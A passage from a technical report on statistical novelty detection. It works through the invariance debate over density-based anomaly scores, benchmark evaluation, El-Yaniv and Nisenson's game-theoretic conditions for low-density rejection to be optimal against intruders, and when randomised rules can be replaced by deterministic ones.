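3. A continuous, invertible change of representation keeps all the information about the object, so it can't change whether the object is anomalous.
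4. A detector with unlimited data and capacity should therefore reach the same verdict under every such change. Le Lan and Dinh call this a principle for anomaly detection.
5. Density does change, because a map that stretches a region lowers the density there. Detectors that use density alone therefore violate the principle.

They support the fourth step by comparison with classification. If c classifies x perfectly, undoing f and then applying c classifies f(x) perfectly. An ideal learner should find the right classifier in either representation.

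Finally, they show how far the density can be changed. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does in several dimensions what Φ did above, replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. The result is uniform on a cube. They also show that one can give every point almost any density. On a line, given a continuous score s(x) that never falls below some positive number, one can define a new coordinate z whose rate of change is p(x)/s(x). Dividing the old density by this rate gives s(x) as the new density. With several coordinates, changing one of them is enough.

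Fixing the distribution in advance does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps any two chosen points but leaves the distribution unchanged. They make the distribution uniform, rotate the inside of a small ball so that the two points change places while the edge stays still, and then undo the first step. The map can move a point from the centre of a standard normal distribution to its tail, and the distribution remains standard normal. Learning a normally distributed representation of the inputs therefore does not guarantee that anomalies lie in the tails.

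One of the paper's examples uses pixel colours. Almost all pixels are nearly black, with each of their three colour values spread evenly between 0 and 10. About one in 1,000 is white, with all three values between 255 and 256, and one in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. (The paper gives the proportion of white pixels as 1001^−3, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) Black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as white ones but are spread over 1,000 times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001, even though the white pixels stand out in the picture. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a low-density rule rejects them first, although a viewer can hardly tell them from black.

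### Is the invariance principle too strong?

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. According to appliedAI TransferLab, which reviewed the paper, the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected it mainly because the conference's reviewers did not accept the principle. TransferLab's review supports their objection with a counterexample.

Some scientists know that the state of a particle lies between 0 and 1 and that its density is constant except in one of n equal intervals, where it is half as high. They want to find that interval, but their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state. By comparing one particle with many others, they learn what share of particles lies below it, which is its cumulative probability. These shares are uniformly distributed whichever interval is sparse, so even unlimited data leave the scientists with their original guess.

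A detector that follows the principle must treat the true states and the shares alike, so it can't find the sparse interval even if a better instrument measures the states directly, whereas low-density rejection can. With ten intervals, the sparse one holds 1/19 of the particles, or about 5.3%, and at that false-alarm limit the rule rejects exactly this interval. More generally, appliedAI TransferLab shows that on a line an invariant method can only reject a set of percentiles fixed before it is given any data.

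The consequences are more severe in higher dimensions, as Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of points implies. Suppose an invariant hard rule depends only on P, and accepts a point a but refuses a point b, both inside the support. The map that exchanges a and b leaves P unchanged, so the rule must still accept a. But invariance also requires the decisions to move with the points, so the rule must now refuse a. This contradiction means that an invariant hard rule must either accept everything or refuse everything. A soft rule must refuse every input with the same probability. Under a false-alarm limit of δ, that probability can be at most δ, so the rule catches at most a share δ of any Q with the same support.

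So the principle can't be a requirement for detectors that learn from P alone. The comparison with classification fails because a classifier has examples of both classes. Changing the representation changes both class distributions but leaves their ratio the same. A novelty detector has examples from only one of the two distributions, so the other has to be assumed.

But the counterexample doesn't justify low-density rejection in arbitrary coordinates. The scientists succeed because they already know that sparseness in the particle's state, measured on its original scale, marks the interval they want. An engineer may have similar knowledge. Logarithms are a sensible scale if thieves' key holds tend to differ from the user's by a factor, spread evenly over short and long holds, while the original times are better if the differences are spread evenly in milliseconds. An engineer who uses whatever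 format the sensor supplies has no such reason for the choice of scale, yet the format still determines which inputs the detector rejects.

appliedAI TransferLab lists three assumptions that people usually make to justify scoring by density: anomalies overlap little with normal inputs, they are rare, and they are not too concentrated in space. Under a fixed false-alarm limit, rarity has no effect on which rule is best. Small overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the table of normal distributions, the lenient Q with standard deviation 2 overlaps heavily with P, while the Q with mean 3 overlaps less and low-density rejection is not the best rule against it. The third assumption does more of the work, since a diffuse Q is close to uniform, but whether Q is diffuse depends on the coordinates.

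Le Lan and Dinh's recommendation is less radical than their principle. They want designers to state their assumptions, for example by scoring inputs with the ratio of p to an explicit background density. Earlier researchers had used backgrounds such as P with added noise or the distribution implied by a compression program. A background is a guess at Q and can be wrong even when it is explicit. If P is standard normal, adding independent normal noise to X gives a wider normal background. That background is lenient, so the rule is again low-density rejection in X. Adding the noise to Y instead would give a different background.

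### Benchmarks with a known source of novel inputs

Researchers usually compare detectors on benchmarks that supply the missing distribution. They train a model on one data set and test whether its scores separate new inputs of the same kind from inputs from another data set, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this task is ordinary binary classification. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio of the two input distributions is the best score at every false-alarm rate.

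The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The likelihood ratio maximises this too. The best score therefore depends on which novel data set the benchmark's designers picked, which a learner without Q doesn't know. Suppose P is standard normal again and inputs are scored by |x|, so that lower-density inputs get higher scores. Against the Q with mean 3, the AUROC is 0.97, close to the best possible 0.98. Against the Q with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/2, the same detector gets 0.30, which is worse than guessing, and reversing the score would give 0.70.

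A high benchmark result therefore shows that the detector ranks inputs much as q/p does for the chosen Q. It is evidence about other novel inputs only as far as they resemble those in the test. In practice they may be quite similar. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by many people. They ranked the methods once against similar photographs from CIFAR-100 and once against several less similar data sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, so the choice between these test sets hardly affected which methods did best.

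Paplhám and colleagues also ranked the methods by how well they identified inputs on which a model's predictions were worse than the best possible ones. This ranking's correlation with the out-of-distribution ranking was only 0.18 for the similar photographs and 0.04 for the others. The result fits the theory, since the likelihood ratio depends on where inputs come from and not on how well a model labels them, although the study tested classifiers' uncertainty scores rather than low-density rejection.

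A learner that doesn't know Q can't compute the best score, however much legitimate data it collects. It can assume a Q, either explicitly or through its choice of coordinates, or estimate the density ratio from a sample of the queries it receives. If it can't do either with confidence, it can still seek the best worst-case guarantee over the distributions an adversary could choose.

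## When low-density rejection is the best hard rule against an adversary

A learner that doesn't know Q can't rank inputs by likelihood ratio, but it can compare rules by their guarantees if it knows the set of query distributions the adversary could choose. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call a valid hard rule hard-optimal if no other valid hard rule has a larger guarantee. They justify low-density rejection by proving that it is hard-optimal when the adversary's set satisfies two conditions, Property A and Property C.

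### The game

The learner commits to a valid rule r before the adversary picks Q from its set. The learner's payoff is ρ(r, Q) and the game is zero-sum, so an adversary who plays optimally leaves the learner with exactly the payoff that r guarantees.

Having to move first can lower the detection rate that the learner can guarantee. In the five-event example with δ = 1/8, the diffuse thief has Q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) and the repetitive thief always produces event 3. If the adversary had to announce the thief first, the learner could catch half of the diffuse thief's attempts or all of the repetitive thief's, so it could guarantee a rate of 1/2. Because the learner has to commit first, it can guarantee only 1/4 with a hard rule, by refusing event 3 alone.

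Keeping P, δ and r secret from the adversary would not raise the guarantee, because an adversary who doesn't know them could still pick the worst distribution by chance. For some sets, the rejection rate can approach a lower limit without reaching it, so no distribution is the worst and the guarantee is that limit.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's 2006 paper analyses the game only for finitely many events and leaves continuous inputs to future work. The 2010 paper adds continuous inputs and words some definitions differently.

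### Property A

A monotone hard rule never rejects an event while accepting a rarer one. In the investment analogy, rarer events cost less, which favors such rules, but a cheap event is worth buying only if the adversary might set a decent selling price for it. Property A rules out adversaries that never would.

The condition concerns every pair of events with p_j < p_k and every Q in the adversary's set with q_j < q_k. Here Q favours the more common event of the pair. The set has Property A if, in every such case, it also contains a distribution Q′ that agrees with Q on all other events and satisfies

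q_j + q′_j ≥ q_k + q′_k.

This is the 2010 wording. The 2006 paper instead asks for two inequalities,

q′_j ≥ q_k and q′_k ≤ q_j.

The two versions are equivalent. Q′ differs from Q only on events j and k, so the pair has the same total weight under both distributions, and each version follows from the other by simple algebra. In the 2006 version, which is easier to picture, an adversary that can put some weight on the more common event can instead put at least as much on the rarer one, and leave the common event with no more than the rare one had. This condition holds if the adversary can swap the two weights.

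The set of all distributions has Property A because it contains every exchange. A set containing only the uniform distribution also has it, because that distribution gives every event equal weight. So does a set containing only the diffuse thief's Q, which gives no event more weight than a rarer one.

A set whose only member is P lacks the property unless P is uniform. When Q = P, a rule's rejection rate on Q is its false-alarm rate, so the best hard rule is the one with the highest false-alarm rate within the limit δ. For example, with P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85) and δ = 0.1, rejecting the second event catches 9%, while low-density rejection, which rejects the first, catches 6%.

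### The swap argument

If the adversary's set has Property A, some monotone hard rule is optimal. The proof shows that any optimal hard rule can be made monotone without lowering its guarantee.

Let r be a valid hard rule with the largest guarantee. One exists because there are only finitely many hard rules on finitely many events. If r isn't monotone, it accepts some event j and refuses a more common event k. Let r* be the rule that refuses j, accepts k and otherwise agrees with r. Its false-alarm rate is p_k − p_j lower than r's, so r* is also valid.

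Now let the adversary answer r* with any Q in the set. The two rules treat all events other than j and k alike, so

ρ(r*, Q) = ρ(r, Q) + q_j − q_k.

If q_j ≥ q_k, then r* refuses at least as much of Q as r does, and r refuses at least its guarantee.

If q_j < q_k, then r* does worse than r on this particular Q. But Property A supplies a Q′ with q′_k ≤ q_j. Let R be the weight that Q puts on the other events that both rules refuse. Q′ puts the same weight on them, so

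ρ(r*, Q) = R + q_j ≥ R + q′_k = ρ(r, Q′).

The adversary could thus have held r to the same rejection rate or lower by playing Q′. In both cases, the rejection rate of r* is at least the rate that r guarantees, so the guaranteed rate of r* is at least as high.

Each swap lowers the false-alarm rate, so no rule can appear twice and the process has to stop. It stops only at a monotone rule, which is then optimal.

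In the five-event example, applying the argument replaces the rule that refuses event 3 with one that refuses event 1. The false-alarm rate falls from 1/8 to 1/16. That leaves exactly enough of the allowed rate to refuse event 2 as well, which gives low-density rejection.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that a condition slightly weaker than Property A is enough for the proof. Under this condition, Q′ may also change the weights of other events, within limits that depend on how they rank by rarity.

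### Where Property A fails

In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's three-event example with Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), low-density rejection catches 1% of inputs from Q, while rejecting event 2 catches 2%. Event 2 is more probable than event 1 under both P and Q, so Property A requires the set to contain another distribution with at least 0.02 on event 1, at most 0.01 on event 2 and 0.97 on event 3. The property fails because Q is the only distribution in the set.

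The loss can be much larger than one percentage point. El-Yaniv and Nisenson extend the example to the set of all distributions with q_2 − q_1 ≥ ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. Refusing event 2 then guarantees a rejection rate of ε, while refusing event 1 guarantees nothing because the adversary can give event 1 zero probability. At ε = 1, the set contains only the distribution that always produces event 2, so refusing event 2 catches every novel input and refusing event 1 catches none.

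Low-density rejection leaves some of its budget unused here, but it can lose even when it uses all of it. Against the diffuse and repetitive thieves, both it and refusing event 3 use the whole 1/8, and low-density rejection still loses. For Property A to hold, there would also have to be a thief who always produces event 1, to match the one who always produces event 3.

Property A is sufficient but not necessary for low-density rejection to be optimal. Suppose the adversary in the three-event example can choose between (0.01, 0.02, 0.97) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97). Refusing event 1 and refusing event 2 both guarantee 0.01, and no valid hard rule guarantees more, so low-density rejection is optimal. But Property A fails for events 1 and 3, because it would require a distribution with at least 0.97 on event 1. This doesn't affect optimality, because event 3 is too common for any valid hard rule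 to refuse and no swap involves it.

### Ties and Property C

Suppose first that no two events are equally probable. A monotone hard rule then refuses the k rarest events, for some k. Low-density rejection uses the largest k that the false-alarm budget allows, so it refuses everything that any other valid monotone rule refuses. Its guarantee is therefore at least as large as theirs, and Property A alone makes it optimal.

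When events have equal probability, there may be several low-density rules. The 2006 paper defines the rule by listing the events so that p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … and rejecting event j if p_1 + … + p_j ≤ δ, which does not fix the order of tied events. The 2010 definition allows the same rules without a list.

A set of distributions has Property C if, for any two events with p_j = p_k and any Q in the set, the set also contains the distribution obtained from Q by swapping q_j and q_k. An adversary choosing from such a set can exploit any difference in how the learner treats equally probable events.

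El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that under Property C every low-density rule has at least as large a guarantee as every valid monotone hard rule. To see why, let r* be a low-density rule and r a valid monotone hard rule, and consider the rarest event that each accepts.

1. If the rarest event accepted by r* is rarer than any event r accepts, then r refuses that event and everything r* refuses. It would have a higher false-alarm rate than r*, which contradicts the definition of a low-density rule.
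2. If r accepts an event that is rarer than any r* accepts, then r* refuses everything r refuses, and the claim is immediate.
3. If the two events are equally probable, both rules refuse all rarer events and no more common ones. Among the tied events r* refuses at least as many as r, though perhaps different ones. Suppose the adversary answers r* with Q. By exchanging the weights of tied events, it can build a Q′ that does to the events refused by r what Q does to some or all of those refused by r*. Then ρ(r, Q′) ≤ ρ(r*, Q), so the guarantee of r is no larger than that of r*.

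Under Property A, some monotone rule is optimal, and under Property C, every low-density rule does at least as well as that one. If both properties hold, every low-density rule is therefore hard-optimal. Without Property C, Property A still ensures that at least one low-density rule is optimal, because the learner can extend an optimal monotone rule until it rejects as much as the false-alarm limit allows. The learner may have to use its knowledge of the adversary's set to identify an optimal low-density rule.

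El-Yaniv and Nisenson illustrate a failure of C with their tied example, P = (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) and δ = 0.1. The first low-density rule rejects events 1, 2 and 3, and the second rejects events 1, 2 and 4. The adversary may choose any Q with q_3 − q_4 > ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. On every such Q, the first rule catches q_3 − q_4 more than the second. The first rule's guarantee is ε, and the second's is 0 because the adversary can put no probability on events 1, 2 and 4.

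This set also breaks Property A, because it contains the distribution that always produces event 3 but not the one that always produces event 1. A set containing only the query distribution Q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10) satisfies Property A but not Property C. Property A holds because no event has more weight than a rarer one, and Property C fails because events 3 and 4 have different weights. The first low-density rule is optimal and catches 75% of Q, while the second catches 65%.

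El-Yaniv and Nisenson's 2006 paper also connects the theorem with the uniform case. It sets up a two-class problem in which the second class is uniform over the events and misses are penalized so heavily that, without the false-alarm limit, the classifier would reject everything. The best classifier within that limit is a low-density rule. So training a detector as if novel inputs were uniform gives a hard-optimal rule for every adversary's set with Properties A and C, even if most of the distributions in the set are far from uniform.

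### Continuous inputs

When P has a density, a hard rule can always have a false-alarm rate of exactly δ. In this setting, El-Yaniv and Nisenson define low-density rejection as accepting a minimum-volume set whose probability under P is exactly 1 − δ. If several sets qualify, each gives a low-density rule.

Regions now take the place of events. Let J and K be two regions within the support of P that don't overlap, with

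P(J) = P(K) and volume(J) ≥ volume(K).

J is then the sparser region on average, or the two are equally dense. The adversary's set has Property A_cont if, for every such pair and every Q in the set with Q(J) < Q(K), it also contains a Q′ that agrees with Q outside the two regions and satisfies

Q(J) + Q′(J) ≥ Q(K) + Q′(K).

As before, it follows that Q′(K) ≤ Q(J). By El-Yaniv and Nisenson's Theorem 30, low-density rejection is hard-optimal whenever the set has this property.

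The proof uses a single swap. Let r be any valid hard rule that uses the whole false-alarm budget and refuses all inputs of zero density, and let r* be low-density rejection. Let J be the region that r* refuses and r accepts, and K the region within the support that r refuses and r* accepts. Both rules refuse exactly δ of P, so P(J) = P(K). If J had a smaller volume than K, replacing K with J in the set that r* accepts would give a smaller set with the same probability. But that set already has the smallest possible volume for its probability, so volume(J) ≥ volume(K). Property A_cont therefore applies to the pair, and the argument for finitely many events carries over with J and K in place of j and k.

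Two regions with equal probability and volume satisfy the conditions in either order, so A_cont already covers ties and the theorem doesn't need a separate Property C.

A more substantial difference is that Property A compares events of unequal probability one for one, since a hard rule has to reject all of an event or none of it, while Property A_cont compares regions of equal probability under P. A set containing only P has Property A_cont, because P gives equal weight to the regions being compared. Every hard rule that uses the full false-alarm allowance then rejects exactly δ of Q, so low-density rejection ties with all the others as optimal. With finitely many events, the same set lacks Property A, and low-density rejection can do worse than another hard rule.

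A_cont isn't necessary either. Suppose P has density 1 on [0, 0.5], 1/2 on [0.5, 1] and 1/4 on [1, 2], and let Q have zero density on the first interval and twice P's density on the other two. With δ = 0.2, low-density rejection rejects four fifths of the last interval and catches 40% of Q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule can catch more, because the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2. But the set that contains only this Q doesn't satisfy A_cont. Let K be a piece of the middle interval with length 0.2, and let J combine a piece of the first interval with length 0.05 and a piece of the last with length 0.2. Each region holds 10% of P, and J has the larger volume, but J holds only 10% of Q while K holds 20%.

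### The theorem depends on how one measures volume

Volume appears twice in A_cont, in the comparison of J with K and in the rule that is optimal under the theorem. A different reference measure changes both.

Suppose a machine's wheel legitimately turns at speeds spread evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 turns a minute, and δ = 0.05. If an engineer records the wheel's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, the density is lowest at high speeds, so the low-density rule rejects speeds above 1,950. If the engineer records the time per turn instead, the density is lowest at low speeds, so the rule rejects speeds below 1,050.

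| Novel inputs | Refusing speeds above 1,950 | Refusing speeds below 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in energy over the legitimate range | 6.6% caught | 3.4% caught |
| Uniform in time per turn over the legitimate range | 2.6% caught | 9.5% caught |

If the adversary's set contains only the first distribution, it has Property A_cont when the engineer measures volume in energy, but not when they measure it in time per turn. With energy, the theorem correctly implies that the first rule is optimal. An engineer must therefore choose a scale before checking whether a set of distributions has the property, and the theorem doesn't specify which scale to choose.

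The set of all distributions that have a density satisfies A_cont on every scale, because the adversary can move all the weight in K to J, whatever J and K are. By the theorem, both engineers' rules are then hard-optimal, although they refuse opposite ends of the range. They are equally good because both have a guarantee of zero. Any hard rule within the limit accepts some region, and the adversary can place all its novel inputs there.

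### What hard-optimal means

The theorems rank hard rules by their guarantees but don't give the size of the largest guarantee. Three adversaries in the five-event example show how uninformative the ranking may be for the learner. Property C holds for all three sets.

| Adversary's set | Guarantee of refusing events 1 and 2 | Guarantee of refusing event 3 | Property A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diffuse thief, and one who produces all five events equally often | 2/5 | 1/5 | holds |
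| The diffuse thief and the repetitive thief | 0 | 1/4 | fails |
| The diffuse and repetitive thieves, one who always produces event 1 and one who always produces event 2 | 0 | 0 | holds |

Low-density rejection is clearly the better rule in the first row, where its guarantee is also useful, but the worse rule in the second. The third row adds two more thieves to the second, which restores Property A and makes low-density rejection hard-optimal again. Its guarantee is still 0, however, and it is optimal only because the added thieves reduce the alternative's guarantee to 0 too.

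Enlarging the adversary's set of distributions cannot raise any rule's guarantee. If a learner adds distributions until Properties A and C hold, low-density rejection becomes optimal partly because other rules' guarantees fall.

Property A also limits the detection rate that a hard rule can guarantee. Suppose the set contains a distribution with weight w on the user's most common event. By Property A, it also contains, for any rarer event, a distribution with weight at least w on that event. Every valid hard rule accepts at least one event, so the adversary can always choose a distribution under which the rule misses at least a share w of the adversary's inputs. No valid hard rule can therefore guarantee a detection rate above 1 − w. If the adversary can produce the most common event every time, w is 1 and no valid hard rule can guarantee any detection.

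The theorems also don't prove that low-density rejection is the only optimal hard rule. El-Yaniv and Nisenson remark that a strict form of Property A would make every optimal hard rule monotone. In the strict form, Q′ exists even when q_j = q_k, and the inequality between the sums is strict. Their example, the set of all distributions that give every event positive probability, doesn't work because the adversary can put almost all the probability on an accepted event and bring the rejection rate arbitrarily close to zero. Every valid hard rule, monotone or not, then has a guarantee of zero. The strict form makes every optimal hard rule monotone only if the set contains a worst distribution for each rule.

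### An intruder who has watched the user

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's own doubt about low-density rejection comes from authentication. A sophisticated intruder may first spy on legitimate use to see which inputs the system accepts, and will then probably imitate a common one. The resulting Q may be even more concentrated on common events than P.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and a user produces thirteen events with probability 0.07 each and a fourteenth with probability 0.09. Low-density rejection refuses one of the thirteen, so an intruder who always produces the fourteenth event gets in every time. The learner could stop this intruder by refusing the fourteenth event instead, at a false-alarm rate of 0.09. The set that contains only this intruder's distribution lacks Property A, because the intruder never attacks with a rarer event.

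The remedy works only if the intruder can't produce any other event. If the intruder can produce any of the fourteen events, then rejecting the fourteenth leaves the other thirteen available for the attack. In that case the adversary's set has Properties A and C and low-density rejection is hard-optimal, but the intruder still gets in every time, as under any other valid hard rule.

It matters whether an intruder has to use common inputs or only prefers them. An intruder who can only replay a recording of one login has to use that input, but one who has learned to imitate the user's whole range of typing rhythms can choose among them, and may have observed which ones the system rejects. Even if records of past attacks showed that intruders favoured common inputs, those intruders might have chosen differently against another rule. The adversary's set in the game therefore has to include every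 distribution the intruder could switch to after the learner commits to a rule.

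## When hard rules lose nothing to randomised ones

Soft rules can beat hard ones when inputs fall into a few events, because a hard rule can't refuse an event only some of the time. With continuous inputs, a hard rule can get around this by always refusing one half of a range of typing speeds, instead of refusing the whole range half the time. Whether that works as well depends on how many query distributions the adversary can choose from and how precisely it can target particular inputs.

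### One known query distribution

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule against a known Q needs to randomise only where the likelihood ratio equals the threshold k, to bring the false-alarm rate up to its allowed limit.

If P has a density, the learner doesn't need randomness even for inputs whose ratio q/p is exactly k. Suppose these inputs hold 10% of P and the false-alarm budget still allows the learner to reject 4% of P. The soft rule rejects each of these inputs with probability 0.4. A hard rule can reject any part of the region that holds 4% of P. Since q = k · p throughout the region, both rules catch the same additional share of Q, 0.04k. If the region were a single input with probability 0.1, no hard rule could do this, because it would have to reject that input always or never.

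### Finitely many query distributions

To lose nothing against several query distributions, a hard rule has to match the soft rule on all of them at once. In the five-event example with the diffuse and repetitive thieves, the best hard rule guarantees catching only 25% of a thief's attempts. The best soft rule refuses events 1 and 2 with probability 0.6 and event 3 with probability 0.4, and catches 40% of either thief's attempts.

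Now suppose that the events are ranges of typing speed, and that the speeds of the user and both thieves are spread evenly within each range. A hard rule can refuse the slowest 60% of the first two ranges and the slowest 40% of the third. It has the same error rates as the soft rule, so it also guarantees 40%.

Real distributions are rarely so even, so one thief may be more likely than another to fall in the slow part of a range. *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) shows that some part of the range still has the required probability under every distribution, provided the distributions are atomless. A distribution is atomless if any region of positive probability contains a smaller region with lower but still positive probability. Every distribution with a density is atomless. For a detector, the theorem means that if P and Q₁, …, Qₘ are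 atomless, then for every soft rule there is a hard rule with the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate on each Qᵢ.

The proof has three steps:

1. List a rule's rejection rates on P, Q₁, …, Qₘ. The lists that soft rules can produce form a closed, bounded, convex set, and hard rules produce all its extreme points, the ones that don't lie between two others.
2. Every other list is a weighted average of finitely many extreme points. Averaging the corresponding hard rules with the same weights gives a soft rule that uses only finitely many refusal probabilities and has the required rates.
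3. Take a region where this new rule refuses with a constant probability c. By a theorem of Lyapunov, some part of the region holds exactly the share c of the region's probability under every one of the distributions. The hard rule refuses that part and accepts the rest of the region.

Dvoretzky and colleagues add that the hard rule can match the original soft rule everywhere except where the soft rule randomises.

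The coin rule, which refuses each input with probability δ, is an extreme test of the theorem. Let P be the standard normal distribution, let δ = 0.05, and let Q be normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A hard rule that refuses only inputs between 1.31 and 1.69 refuses about 5% of each distribution, like the coin rule. It refuses almost nothing from a second query distribution with mean −3, but a hard rule that refuses inputs whose distance from zero is between 1.59 and 1.87 refuses about 5% of all three. Neither hard rule is a good detector, but they show that a hard rule can match the refusal rates of even a rule that ignores its input, and that the region it refuses may have to change with each query distribution added.

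### Checking the conditions

The earlier sensor violates the atomless condition because it reports the code 99 in 30% of readings. In general, no hard rule is exactly equivalent to a soft rule that rejects this code 10% of the time.

The theorem also assumes finitely many possible decisions, which is no restriction for a detector that either accepts or refuses. For cases where the hard rule must reproduce the whole distribution of decisions, Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets*, cite an extension to countably many decisions and a counterexample in which the decision can be any number from −1 to 1. If the hard rule only has to reproduce the expected losses, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005) prove the result for a much wider class of decision sets in *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*.

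The theorem's limit to finitely many distributions matters more here. The theorem still covers some infinite sets of distributions available to the adversary, because a rule's rejection rate on a mixture is the weighted average of its rates on the components. A hard rule that matches a soft one on Q₁, …, Qₘ therefore also matches it on all their mixtures. But the theorem doesn't extend to every infinite set, and Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz's *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (1951) gives counterexamples.

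Against the set of all distributions with a density, every hard rule guarantees a detection rate of zero, while the coin rule guarantees δ.

Dvoretzky and colleagues also give conditions under which a hard rule can come arbitrarily close to a soft one, and smoothness can have this effect. Suppose that a hard rule cuts the line into cells of length h and refuses the first 5% of each cell. Its rejection rate on Q can differ from 5% only because q varies within cells. Adding up the differences shows that the total is at most

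δ(1 − δ) · h · (the total rise and fall of q).

A density with a single peak of height 0.4 rises and falls by 0.8 in total. With h = 0.1, the difference is less than 0.4 percentage points, so this one hard rule rejects between 4.6% and 5.4% of inputs from any such distribution. An adversary who can aim between the stripes can still have every input accepted.

### Requiring Q to differ from P is not enough

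For finitely many events, El-Yaniv and Nisenson restrict the adversary by requiring its distribution to differ from P by at least a fixed amount Λ. One of their measures of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

If an adversary always produces the same event, and that event has probability pᵢ under P, the adversary's divergence from P is log(1/pᵢ). A large enough Λ therefore prevents the adversary from always producing the user's most common event.

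With continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral and the restriction has no effect on the guarantee. This is because the input space can be cut into N regions that each hold 1/N of P. Conditioning P on one region multiplies its density there by N, so the resulting distribution has divergence log N. The adversary can therefore satisfy the constraint for any Λ by choosing N large enough.

For any rule, the average rejection rate over these N distributions is the rule's false-alarm rate, which is at most δ, so the rate on at least one of them is at most δ. No soft rule can therefore guarantee a rejection rate above δ, and the coin rule achieves δ. Against a hard rule, the adversary can choose a region small enough to fit inside the accepted set, so no hard rule can guarantee a rejection rate above zero.

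A stricter requirement only makes the attack more concentrated. If P is standard normal and Λ is 10 bits (with base-2 logarithms), the adversary can restrict P to the interval from −0.0012 to 0.0012. At 20 bits, the interval is about a thousand times shorter.

Dividing the line into bins restores the restriction, but its strength then depends on the bin width. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's numerical examples include normal distributions cut into 50 bins between −10 and 10. For the standard normal, the most likely bin has probability 15.5% under P, so a Λ above 2.7 bits prevents the adversary from using that bin every time. With 5,000 bins, the most likely bin has probability only 0.16%, and Λ would have to exceed 9.3 bits. A Λ of 5 bits would therefore stop the attack with 50 bins but permit it with 5,000, even though the user and the thief are the same.

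### Limiting how concentrated the adversary can be

The trouble with a minimum divergence is that it permits concentrated attacks, which are the ones that defeat a hard rule. A more direct restriction is a cap on the density of Q,

q(x) ≤ M for every x.

The adversary then has to spread its inputs over a volume of at least 1/M. Physical limits can impose a cap. Suppose a thief can aim for any key-hold time but misses by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The density of the resulting times never exceeds 0.399/σ, whatever time the thief aims for.

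Consider a hard rule that accepts a region of volume V. The worst query distribution fills this region to the cap, which puts a share MV of the novel inputs there, and places the rest where the rule refuses them. The rule therefore has a guarantee of

1 − MV,

or zero if MV is more than 1. The learner maximises the guarantee by making V as small as the false-alarm budget allows, so a minimum-volume set gives the best hard rule.

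This agrees with El-Yaniv and Nisenson's theorem for continuous inputs, because the capped distributions satisfy its condition, Property A_cont. If regions J and K hold equal shares of P, J has at least the volume of K, and Q puts more weight on K, the adversary can exchange the two regions' weights and spread each evenly over its new region without breaking the cap. The formula also gives the size of the guarantee, which the theorem doesn't. For the standard normal with δ = 0.05, V is 3.92, so at M = 0.1 low-density rejection catches at least 60.8% of the novel inputs.

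The cap on density, like volume, depends on the reference measure, so capping the density of a time in milliseconds is a different restriction from capping the density of its logarithm.

### When no soft rule can do better

For continuous inputs, El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider only hard rules. The argument below, derived for this report using the method behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows when soft rules can't improve on low-density rejection under a density cap.

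Let L be the level set {x : p(x) ≥ t}, and suppose that it holds exactly 1 − δ of P and has volume V. If

M(V + δ/t) ≤ 1,

then no valid rule, hard or soft, has a guarantee above 1 − MV.

The proof constructs a query distribution on which no rule can do better. Its density is q = M · b, where b(x) = 1 in L and b(x) lies between p(x)/t and 1 outside L. The cap holds because b never exceeds 1. For q to be a probability density, b must integrate to 1/M. At its lowest permitted values, b integrates to V + δ/t, because P puts a share δ outside L. By assumption, V + δ/t is at most 1/M. The adversary can make up any shortfall by raising b towards 1 outside L, provided there is enough volume there, as there always is on an unbounded line.

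Now let a(x) be the probability with which some valid rule accepts x, and let a*(x) be the same for low-density rejection, so that a* is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere. At every x,

[a(x) − a*(x)] · [b(x) − p(x)/t] ≥ 0.

Inside L, a can't exceed a* and p/t is at least 1, so neither factor is positive. Outside L, a* is zero and b is at least p/t, so neither factor is negative. Integrating over all inputs gives

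∫ab − ∫a*b ≥ (1/t) · (∫ap − ∫a*p) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because every valid rule accepts at least 1 − δ of P. Multiplying by M shows that the other rule accepts at least as much of Q as low-density rejection does, which is MV. Its guarantee is therefore at most 1 − MV.

For the standard normal with δ = 0.05, t is about 0.058 and δ/t is about 0.86. The condition becomes 4.78 · M ≤ 1, so it holds for M up to 0.209. The thief with imperfect aim meets it if the error has a standard deviation of at least 1.9, nearly twice the user's own. The guarantee based on the cap is cautious for such a thief. It is about 22% at σ = 2, but low-density rejection would catch 32.7% of the thief's attempts even if the thief always aimed at the user's average.

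### When the adversary can concentrate more

Above M = 0.209, a soft rule does better for this P. The table gives the guarantees of low-density rejection and the best soft rule. The coin rule guarantees 0.05 throughout.

| Cap M | Low-density rejection | Best soft rule | What the best soft rule refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.608 | 0.608 | everything outside ±1.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.216 | 0.216 | everything outside ±1.96 |
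| 0.22 | 0.138 | 0.145 | inputs outside ±1.82, with probability 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.094 | inputs outside ±1.48, with probability 0.36 |
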